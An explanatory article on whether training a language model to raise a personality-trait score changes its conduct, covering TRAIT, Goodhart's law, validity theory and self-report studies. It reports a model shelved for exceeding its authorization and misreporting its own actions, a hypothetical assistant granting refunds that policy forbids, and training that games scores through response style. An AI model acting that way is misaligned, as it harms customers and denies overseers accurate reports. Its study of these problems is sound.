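# When Training a Language Model to Score Higher on a Trait Changes How It Behaves

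## Trait scores, dispositions and conduct in language models

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers and developers often describe these models with words that psychologists use for people, such as agreeable, honest or warm, and support the descriptions with trait scores, which are numbers meant to show how strongly a model has a trait. A trait score can also serve as a training target. Suppose engineers train a company's customer-support assistant on new examples until its agreeableness score rises from 60 to 85 out of 100, and then want to know whether it will treat customers differently. The assistant may have become more patient with angry people, or it may be as curt as before and only pick kinder options on the test. It may also have become more willing to grant refunds that company policy forbids, which the agreeableness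 score does not distinguish from kindness.

### Three kinds of trait score

Early studies gave language models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) asked a model to rate short statements, such as "I value cooperation over competition", from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). They took the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model didn't write a response. The score for a trait is usually the average of the ratings on its items, as Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe for one common questionnaire in *Humanizing LLMs*. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 on four items would give a score of 4.0. Such a score is a self-report because it is based on the model's ratings of itself.

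Some tests replace statements about the self with multiple-choice scenarios, which psychologists call situational judgment tests. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The extraverted answers are to keep the walks social or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The introverted answers are to walk alone or to take up a quiet, solitary hobby. The model recommends an action instead of describing itself, and the researchers decide beforehand which recommendations count towards the trait.

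Judged behaviour is scored by having a person, a second model or a small classifier rate what the model freely writes or does. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) give the example of asking a model to write what it would do as a passer-by who sees children throwing rocks at a small dog that cannot get away. In their experiments, such answers are scored by a classifier trained on 500 statements that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. Developers also run tests in which the model carries out a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users, including one that involves a broken search tool.

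These methods differ in how directly they measure the behaviour that a developer cares about. A model can rate itself as cooperative, or write that it would rescue a dog, without compromising anything else it is doing. A test inside a real task measures behaviour more directly, but the rating then depends on the judge, who may mistake a polite tone for an honest report.

### The Big Five and TRAIT

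Most of this work uses the Big Five, a model of human personality with five dimensions. Openness covers imagination and interest in ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, duty and self-discipline, and extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness concerns how a person treats others, and neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger and low mood. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures all five with 44 short statements.

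Each dimension includes several narrower facets. For agreeableness, Lee and colleagues list trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. A support assistant that gives way whenever a customer insists shows more compliance, but it may show less straightforwardness if giving way means confirming something false. Two models with the same agreeableness score can therefore behave quite differently.

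Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, a scenario test with 8,000 questions. It covers the Big Five and the Dark Triad, a set of three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to others), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers started from the 44 statements of the BFI and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire for those three traits. GPT-4 expanded these 71 statements into 1,600 more specific descriptions, turning "I'm outgoing and sociable", for instance, into a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario and a question for each. Every question has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

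The researchers score a model using the probability it gives to each option, averaged over two orderings of the options. A score near 100 means the model almost always favours the high-trait answers. Two psychology professionals labelled the options for a sample of 200 items as high or low, and they agreed with the intended label 97.5% of the time.

TRAIT avoids some of the problems that human questionnaires such as the BFI have when given to language models. Across eight models, 53.9% of free-form answers to the BFI were refusals, compared with 3.1% for TRAIT's Big Five questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 62.0% of answers on the BFI and 33.5% on TRAIT. Averaging over orderings still matters because a third of TRAIT answers depended on the order of the options, which has nothing to do with personality.

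For their main validity check, Lee and colleagues instructed models to be high or low in a trait and counted how often the score moved in the instructed direction. For the Big Five, it did so in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT and 45.0% on the BFI. This establishes only that the score responds to an instruction about the trait, not that a model with a higher score acts differently once the test is over. The researchers leave extended dialogue and open-ended writing to later work.

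### Disposition, conduct and predictive validity

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including untested ones. The term does not imply feelings or an inner life. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, interpret the traits they measure as stable behavioural tendencies and expressly not as human personality. Researchers disagree about whether models have such tendencies to any useful degree, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the sceptical side in its title.

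The TRAIT data suggest how inconsistent a model's tendencies can be across situations. Each description appears in five scenarios, so Lee and colleagues could count how often a model made the same kind of choice in all five. It did so for 61.2% of narcissism descriptions but 11.7% of agreeableness descriptions. Another 51.9% of the agreeableness descriptions split three to two. Five tosses of a fair coin would all match about 6% of the time and split three to two about 63% of the time, so the model's choices on agreeableness depended heavily on the scenario. An average over a thousand agreeableness questions can still be steady, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do in one particular conversation.

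Conduct is what a model does in tasks and conversations other than the test. For the support assistant, conduct includes how it answers a rude message, whether it corrects a customer who has misread the contract, and what it does with a refund request outside the rules. What counts as conduct depends on the test. If the company scores recorded refund conversations and trains on that score, behaviour in those conversations becomes part of the test, and evidence about conduct has to come from other tasks or conversations.

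Predictive validity is the degree to which a trait score predicts conduct. If agreeableness scores have it, models that score higher should generally treat users more agreeably. Reliability requires only consistent results, so a reliable questionnaire can still give the same wrong answer every time. The closest thing to predictive validity that Serapio-García and colleagues measured is criterion validity, the relation between a test and outside outcomes that theory connects to it. They correlated the Big Five scores with 11 other tests and checked whether the correlations were at least as strong as those reported for humans. Those 11 tests were also psychometric, so a good result shows that a model's answers are consistent across questionnaires, but not that they predict its conduct. Yost and colleagues found that scores from scenario tests predicted results on separate benchmarks, including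 TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Self-reports are often only weakly linked to behaviour, so *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) rewrites questionnaire statements as situations in which the model advises a user and must back one of two actions. Even a strong link would not settle the support company's problem. Researchers establish predictive validity by comparing different models, or one model under different instructions, whereas the company has deliberately raised a single model's score. The earlier link between score and behaviour may not hold after that change, because a measure tends to become less useful once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

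### How developers change a model

A model's behaviour depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers that turn that text into an output. Training changes the weights.

In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual text more probable. The resulting base model can continue a legal brief or a quarrel on an internet forum, but it does not consistently act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a reply the developer wants, and the model learns to imitate the reply. To raise agreeableness this way, the support company would collect agreeable replies.

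Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply in each pair labeled. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate scoring model. It measures how far each reply's probability has moved from its value in the starting model, and adjusts the weights to raise the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, a reward model trained to imitate human preferences, or a trait test. The developer specifies only what earns a high score, so training can reinforce any behaviour that earns one, including behaviour the developer did not have in mind.

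A persona prompt tells the model what character to adopt, for example an assistant with high extraversion. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its direct effect ends when the developer removes it, but it can change scores substantially. When Lee and colleagues instructed four models to be high or low in each TRAIT trait, the answers matched the instruction with an average score of 85.2 out of 100. High psychopathy was harder to produce, at 79.8, and the researchers suspect that earlier safety training suppressed it.

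The same study followed one family of models through two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model Llama 2 7B on a general collection of instructions and replies raised its agreeableness score by 22.9 points, and preference training with DPO then added 0.6. The instruction data contained more agreeable than disagreeable text, whereas the preference data were almost evenly balanced, so DPO had little to push the score in either direction. The difference therefore reflects the datasets more than the methods, and is not evidence that preference training hardly affects traits. Fine-tuning also lowered extraversion by 22.9 points and psychopathy by 49.8, although the developers of the fine-tuned model had set out to make it follow instructions.

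### Three outcomes of raising a score

When a developer trains a model to score higher on a trait, such as a support assistant on agreeableness, a rise in the score can reflect three kinds of change. First, the model may answer the test differently but treat users as it did before. This is possible because the score depends on many things besides the trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lists among them the wording of the prompt, the aims of earlier alignment training and the model's habits of refusal. Second, the disposition named by the score may have changed, so that the assistant is more considerate even in conversations unlike any test item. Third, a different disposition, such as a readiness to give in, may have changed and raised the agreeableness score.

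One training run can produce a mixture of these. A score might rise by 25 points because the model has become slightly kinder and much more compliant, and has picked up the habit of choosing the flattering option. Other mixtures could produce the same score, so finding out what changed takes evidence from outside the test.

Changing one trait without changing others is hard, even with a persona prompt. Lee and colleagues told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to be low in agreeableness and specified no other trait. It scored 7.3 on agreeableness, as intended, but also 81.3 on psychopathy and 83.0 on Machiavellianism. These scores all come from the same test, so they don't show how the model would have behaved elsewhere. They do suggest that an instruction to be less agreeable, which a developer might write to get franker criticism, can produce a much nastier character than the developer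 wanted.

The difference between a better score and better conduct matters in practice because developers now base release decisions partly on tests of behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, including cases in which it did not accurately disclose its own actions.

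Neither account says whether the training that made the model less lazy also made it overstep its instructions. The two could plausibly be connected, since a model that pushes harder to finish a task has more chances to exceed what the user authorized. A laziness score alone would have shown only an improvement, but OpenAI caught the problem because it also tested for other tendencies. If it had then trained the model on those same tests until it passed, the passing results would have been weaker evidence for releasing the model than the earlier failures were against releasing it.

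## Causal routes by which training can raise a score

Goodhart's law, the principle that a test loses value once developers train on it, comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. For example, a central bank may notice that inflation follows one measure of the money supply. If the bank then restricts that measure, lenders and borrowers can switch to forms of credit outside it, and inflation may stop following the measure.

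In the same way, whether the support company's agreeableness score still predicts conduct after training depends on what the training changed.

### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more precisely. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scorer also favours errors that raise scores, so the winner is usually worse than it looks. In extremal Goodhart, pushing a score to unusual values leads to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, acting on the system to raise the score changes the relationship between score and goal. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits someone else's reliance on the score.

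The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional mechanism isn't Goodhart's law. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and a scout who knows only their heights will probably miss the best player, but height remains as good a guide as before. This is a fair point about Goodhart's wording, which refers to a regularity collapsing, and none does here. The mechanism still matters for trait scores, because a developer who tests many models and reports the highest score will usually overstate how good that model is.

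Causal Goodhart can occur even when everyone understands the system correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate, but a large group of windmills changes the wind in the area, so the original speeds no longer apply. Training likewise changes the language model that the score describes. In trait training, the concern is that training will raise the score by some means other than changing the disposition.

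### Where training acts

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by the point at which someone intervenes.

Training can raise a score by acting on a shared cause, a factor that produces both the score and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, results on both tests can improve. The students then differ less in one of the skills that made their results correlate, so the correlation will probably fall. In trait training, the natural shared cause is the disposition itself, since a considerate model will tend to choose considerate answers on the test and to be patient with customers. Training that makes the model more considerate improves both, which would be a success for the support company. Manheim and Garrabrant include this case because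 the score becomes a poorer guide for further decisions, but they add that the overall outcome need not be worse.

Training can also raise a score by changing something that lies between the trait and the score. A considerate disposition might lead a model to describe itself as considerate, and that self-description might produce high ratings on a questionnaire. Engineers who train the model on sentences such as "I am patient with difficult people" change the self-description directly. The ratings then rise whatever the model's disposition, so they no longer provide information about it. This assumes that the self-description affects only the ratings. If it also affects how the model treats customers, the same training will change the model's conduct. Only experiments can establish whether language models have such a link.

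Metric manipulation changes the score directly without changing the disposition. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a teacher altering grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless for measuring it. A close equivalent for a language model is training it on the test's own questions with the high-trait answers marked as correct. Training can also teach the model a response style, a habit of answering that affects scores regardless of the trait being measured, such as agreeing with every statement or choosing the most flattering option.

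A model that has memorized the answers to one questionnaire will gain little on another with new items, but a model that has learned to describe itself differently, or to choose flattering options, will score higher on both. Higher scores on both questionnaires are therefore weak evidence that the model's disposition has changed.

Training doesn't necessarily act on a shared cause. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave an early hypothetical example from language models. Informativeness may tend to make answers both longer and better, so a reward model that learns from human preferences may come to use length as a proxy for quality. Training against that reward model can then make answers longer without making them more informative or better. The researchers also report that, in other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very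 long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call a similar pattern among people the "cobra effect", after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. In their formal version, an agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. A training algorithm can have the same result without having aims. If a flattering style of answer earns reward, training will strengthen it, even if models had hardly differed in that style before.

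### A simple model of score and conduct

Two equations make these routes easier to compare:

S = D + R + e

C = D + u

S is the trait score, and C is a measure of conduct on the same scale. D is the disposition, and R is response style. The term e stands for chance influences on the score, such as the order of the options, and u stands for everything else that affects conduct, such as the details of a particular conversation. The equations are simplified in that they give D the same weight in the score and in conduct, and leave out any effect of R on conduct.

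Chance effects average out, so the average gain in the score is the change in D plus the change in R, while the average gain in conduct is the change in D alone. Suppose training raises the support assistant's agreeableness score by 10 points.

| Source of the gain | Change in score | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points from D | +10 | +10 |
| 10 points from R | +10 | 0 |
| 3 points from D and 7 from R | +10 | +3 |

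The transfer ratio is the gain on an untrained measure divided by the gain on the trained one, in the same units. The score rises equally in all three rows, but the ratio is 1.0 in the first, 0 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Conduct can also get worse while the score improves. If R rises by 12 points and D falls by 2, the score still rises by 10, but customers get a less considerate assistant.

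The equations leave out a third outcome, in which training changes a disposition other than the one the score is named after. Let G be a readiness to give in that raises the agreeableness score as much as D does, so the score is D + G + R + e. Patience with customers depends on D, but the number of refunds outside company policy depends on G. If 3 points of a 10-point gain come from D and 7 from G, patience improves by 3 points and the tendency to grant improper refunds rises by 7. The assistant's conduct has changed a great deal, but an engineer who measured only patience would find a transfer ratio of 0.3 and might conclude that most of the gain was superficial.

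### Choosing a model and training one

The company could also get a higher score without training, by testing ten finished models and deploying the one that scores highest. This avoids causal Goodhart because choosing a model does not change it, so whatever relationship existed between score and conduct among the ten models still holds.

Selection is still subject to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scorers to be less extreme on another measure. Suppose that across finished models D has a variance of 4, that R, e and u each have a variance of 1, and that all four are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the score is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for this situation, the expected advantage in D equals the advantage in the score multiplied by D's share of the score's variance, here 4/6. The best of ten models will on average score about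 3.8 points above the mean. About 2.5 of those points come from D, 0.6 from R and 0.6 from chance, so the company should expect conduct about 2.5 points better than average. On a second run of the test, the expected lead would fall to about 3.1 points because the contribution of chance would disappear, while R would still contribute because the model would have the same response style.

No such calculation is possible for training, because the variances describe how existing models differ and don't determine which term a particular set of training examples will move. In the example, R has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a 7-point rise would practically never appear among untrained models, but a few thousand suitable examples might produce it. Even if a very large study of untrained models showed that D accounts for most differences in score, we couldn't predict from it that R would account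 for most of the gain from training.

The advantage of selection depends on where the candidates come from. If the company trains ten models towards the test before picking the highest scorer, the training has already changed the relationship between score and conduct, and this affects the choice. Suppose the training leaves all ten with nearly the same disposition, so that the variance of D is only 0.25. D's share of the variance in the score is then 0.25/2.25, so each extra point of score predicts only 0.11 points of D. Most of the winner's lead will come from response style and luck.

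Selection can also fail badly through extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then had a language model write *n* replies to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy rated highest. This method, called best-of-*n* sampling, doesn't change the model's weights. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen replies first rose and then fell, closely following the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers fitted the formula to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

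They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection favours replies unlike those the proxy learned from. They also tried reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. At a given proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-*n*, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. Selection therefore rules out one specific failure, but it may not always give better results than training.

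### Average gains and correlations

Goodhart's own wording is about a statistical regularity, which for trait scores would be the correlation between score and conduct across models. The company's question is whether its assistant's conduct has improved. The correlation can survive training even if that conduct has not improved, and it can collapse even if it has.

When the terms are independent, the correlation of S and C is the variance of D divided by the square root of the product of the variances of S and C. The variance of S is 6 and the variance of C is 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 4/√30, or about 0.73.

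In the shared-cause case, suppose a developer trains a family of models to nearly the same, much higher level of D. If the variance of D falls from 4 to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/√(2.25 × 1.25), or 0.15. Every model now treats customers better than it did before, but the score has become a poor guide to which model treats them best.

Now suppose the training leaves D unchanged and teaches every model the same flattering response style, which adds 10 points to each score. Adding a constant to one variable doesn't change a correlation, so it stays at 0.73. A researcher who repeated the validation study on the trained models would find that the test ranks them as well as before, even though customers would notice no difference in the models after the 10-point increase.

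| | Correlation of S and C | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | – |
| All models reach nearly the same higher D | 0.15 | Improved |
| Every score rises by the same amount through R | 0.73 | None |

In practice, training is unlikely to add exactly the same amount to every score. If some models acquire much more of the response style than others, so that the variance of R rises from 1 to 9, the correlation falls to 4/√70, or 0.48, again with no change in conduct. The correlation can therefore fall whether or not conduct improves.

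The same separation can appear when a developer selects among models without training them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied cases above a cutoff on the proxy as that cutoff rises. They call the result benign when the correlation between proxy and goal tends to zero while the goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance, as in this example. Across all models, the correlation between S and D is 0.82. Among models that score at least 5 points above average, the correlation is 0.43 and the average D is 3.9 points above the mean. With a cutoff of 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.29 and the average D rises to 7.0 points above the mean.

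Their results are less reassuring when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. In one case, where large errors tended to accompany low values of the goal, stricter selection pushed the goal's value towards its minimum. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. A developer who always deploys the top scorer could see a similar effect from a response style that is usually mild but occasionally extreme.

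A correlation across models helps a developer rank them, but to find out whether training changed behavior, the developer has to measure average behavior before and after training.

### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, classify these responses by their effects. A response is gaming if it changes the algorithm's prediction without changing the quality the algorithm is supposed to predict, and improvement if it changes that quality for the better.

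Their main example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this may contribute more. The extra contributions are gaming if skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, and improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. The company's existing data may show the same correlation between skill and contributions in either case.

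Training on a score that measures only an effect of a desired quality can still improve the quality. This matters for trait training because test answers are at best effects of a disposition. Miller and colleagues give an example that counters the rule that a developer should score only causes to avoid gaming. A factor X raises skill, skill raises a visible feature Z, and the employer scores only Z. The applicant can change X, Z or both, and the outcome depends on a number k in the formula for the effort required. If k is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising each separately. The average change in skill is −k. For example, if the rest of the formula leads the applicant to raise Z by 1 point, skill rises by 0.5 when k is −0.5, stays the same when k is zero, and falls by 0.5 when k is 0.5. Skill might fall if producing many trivial contributions took time away from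 study.

The effect of training on a model's disposition depends on whether the changes that most readily raise the score also change the disposition. If the training set contains many different considerate acts, the model may fit them all most easily by becoming more considerate in general. But if it contains fifty fixed questions and their answers, learning the answers may be easier.

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing incentives that produce improvement requires solving a difficult causal inference problem. Past scores and outcomes alone are generally not enough to solve it. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out that a decision-maker can get more evidence by trying a rule and observing what happens. Their example is insurers who charge less to drivers who have completed a driving course. Perhaps only careful people used to take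 such courses, and a reckless driver who takes one for the discount will have as many accidents as before. Or perhaps the course teaches safer driving, so the discount reduces accidents. Drivers earn the same certificate in both cases, but the insurer can distinguish the cases by offering the discount and counting accidents.

A model developer is in a better position than the insurer because it can train a copy of the model to score higher, keep the original for comparison, and give both the same conversations. This requires a training run and a good measure of conduct, but not a theory of how the model works internally.

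### Validity as a causal relation

Predictive validity is a matter of correlation, but Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a causal definition of validity in *The concept of validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. They conclude that research on validity should examine how an attribute affects test scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. By this standard, the correlations between questionnaires that Serapio-García and colleagues calculated would not establish that any of the questionnaires measures agreeableness.

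The causal definition of validity requires more than a correlation, but training can still raise the score on a valid test without changing the disposition. In the equation S = D + R + e, the test is valid because the disposition exists and affects the score, yet the score can rise by 10 points through R alone. Similarly, a bathroom scale is a valid measure of body weight, and a person can raise the reading by picking up a suitcase. Validity in this sense means that a change in the disposition will change the score. To infer a changed disposition from a higher score, a developer also needs to know that nothing else affecting the score has changed. Psychometricians call a version of this requirement measurement invariance. For a trait test, it would mean that trained and untrained models with the same disposition get the same score on average.

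In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warned against drawing conclusions about one individual from differences between individuals. Intelligence may explain why Einstein would score higher than someone else on an IQ test, but it doesn't follow that a force called intelligence, which could have been stronger or weaker, operates in the same way within Einstein. They contrast this with height. Einstein in platform shoes could reach the upper shelves of a library just as a taller person could, so for this purpose raising his height is equivalent to replacing him with a taller man. For psychological traits, that equivalence needs separate evidence.

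Trait training depends on the same equivalence. Suppose untrained models that score 85 treat customers well, and a company trains its own model from 60 to 85. The company can safely conclude that its model will also treat customers well only if, for this purpose, the model is interchangeable with one that scored 85 without training. Comparisons among untrained models cannot show that it is.

### If a disposition is only a summary

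The analysis so far treats a disposition as a cause of answers and conduct. A sceptic may reply that "agreeable" is just a convenient description of many separate behaviours. On this view, agreeableness does not cause a model to be patient, just as a high batting average does not cause a cricketer to score runs.

Borsboom and colleagues (2003) describe both positions. In a reflective model, the trait causes the answers, so a dominant person agrees with statements about wanting power because they are dominant. In a formative model, the trait summarizes its indicators. Their example is socioeconomic status, which might be calculated from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status without being caused by it. Personality researchers usually assume a reflective model. For language models, the sceptic can point to the TRAIT data, where choices on agreeableness varied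 more between scenarios than we would expect from a single strong cause.

If the sceptic is right, D in the equations does not refer to a cause, and by the causal definition of validity the test does not measure agreeableness. The company still needs to know whether the trained answers generalize to untrained conduct. Suppose that agreeableness is the average of a model's behaviour over all the situations that matter, that the test covers 5% of them, and that training raises behaviour on the test by 10 points. If nothing changes elsewhere, the overall average rises by 0.5 points. The model is then slightly more agreeable by definition, but customers outside the tested situations will see no difference. If behaviour elsewhere improves by 3 points, the average rises by 3.35. The developer would check for generalization as before, by comparing the gain outside the test, here 3 points, with the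 gain of 10 on the test.

Even without a single underlying disposition, there is reason to expect some generalization. The same weights produce both the test answers and the replies to customers, so training on the answers can alter the replies. How far the change spreads may depend on how much the model's processing of the two tasks overlaps. If training has strengthened one underlying cause, the improvement should appear fairly evenly, even in situations unlike the test. If agreeableness is instead a collection of loosely connected habits, the improvement should be largest in situations that resemble the training examples and shrink as situations become less similar. A support company that trained on short written dilemmas would therefore learn more about how far the improvement extends by testing the model on a long, angry billing dispute than on more dilemmas.

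## How well trait scores predict conduct before they are optimized

Training on a trait score makes sense only if something, such as a disposition, connects the score to conduct. Researchers can look for that connection before training by comparing scores with conduct across existing models, or in one model under different instructions.

Some of these studies find almost no link between trait scores and conduct, and others find a strong one, largely because they give models different questions and vary different factors.

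### General traits and specific intentions

Broad personality traits predict single acts poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which correlations between traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a person's intention to perform a particular act predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47. These questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions explain their acts, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the expectations of others, and how much control they think they have. One intention item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", while a comparable Big Five item reads "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

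Some of the same researchers had reported in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) that models' self-reports did not predict their choices in tasks. That result could mean that models' answers have little to do with their behaviour, or only that the Big Five is too general. To find out, Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of question to 11 models and had each model carry out four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many cards to turn over when some bring rewards and others bring penalties.
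- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, reads someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The researchers count how often it switches.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, rates its confidence, and rates it again after reviewing its answers.
- **Implicit bias.** The model takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily it pairs social groups with stereotyped words.

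The researchers ran every model under 27 combinations of system prompt (standing instructions), temperature (how random the output is) and random seed. They used two versions of the questionnaire with each combination, such as one about playing cautiously and one about seeking gains, which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. The correlations therefore measure whether the same model acted more on an intention in the runs where it reported that intention more strongly.

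When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to questions about specific intentions and attitudes correlated 0.40 on average with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the human range. For the Big Five, even the best trait for each of these tasks averaged only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three had a statistically significant correlation, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the predicted direction.

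The researchers treat implicit bias separately because the theory covers deliberate acts, while the test measures automatic associations. The correlation for implicit bias was −0.59, so models tended to make more stereotyped pairings on runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Across all four tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which comes from the same developer. A company therefore could not assume that a questionnaire that predicts one model's conduct will also predict its successor's.

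### A shared cause or priming

A model's self-report may correlate with its behaviour in the same conversation for two reasons. The two may have a shared cause, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. Or the model's earlier answers may prime its later behaviour, because they are still part of the text from which it predicts its reply. A model that has just endorsed careful play may play carefully for that reason alone, and the questions themselves can also suggest a policy.

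To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the system prompt, temperature and seed the same. A shared cause could still produce a correlation, but the model's earlier answers could not influence its behavior on the task.

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
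|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. Self-reports were fairly stable across the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for behaviour was −0.02. In Qwen3 235B, the correlation for behaviour was −0.96, so the settings that made it defer more with the questionnaire in view made it defer less without it. Across the four tasks as a whole, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour.

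The support company will not start every customer's chat with a personality questionnaire. But if it validates its agreeableness test by asking the assistant about refunds and then presenting a refund request in the same conversation, it may measure only how well the assistant follows its own recent answers.

Honesty is the best candidate for a positive shared cause, although the researchers call it provisional. They could not run one of their response-style checks on it because its two questionnaire versions, one about calibrated confidence and the other about stable confidence, are not opposites.

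The result for implicit bias also held after separation, and the researchers attribute it to a common origin in training. If they are right, training that strengthened whatever makes a model profess fairness could also make its associations more stereotyped. But each model's weights were the same in all 54 conditions, so the correlation reflects the effects of prompts and sampling settings. Changing the weights could affect the two measures differently.

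Persona prompts did not restore the lost links between self-reports and behavior. The researchers gave each model 30 character descriptions that varied in background, occupation and personality. With these personas, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. Across separate conversations, however, the correlation with behavior rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models without a clear link gained one. An assistant given a patient persona might therefore describe itself as patient every time without making more patient choices.

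### How much of a score is response bias

One reason for weak links between trait scores and conduct could be that the scores mostly measure something other than the trait. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had found that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff measured how much of the variation between models comes from answering habits like this. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

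Their method relies on reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious respondent should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. A respondent that favours high numbers will agree with both. If F is the average rating on forward items and V the average on reverse items, then on a scale from 1 to 5:

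trait = 3 + (F − V)/2

bias = (F + V)/2 − 3

| Respondent | F | V | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average anxiety, favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Average anxiety, favours low numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

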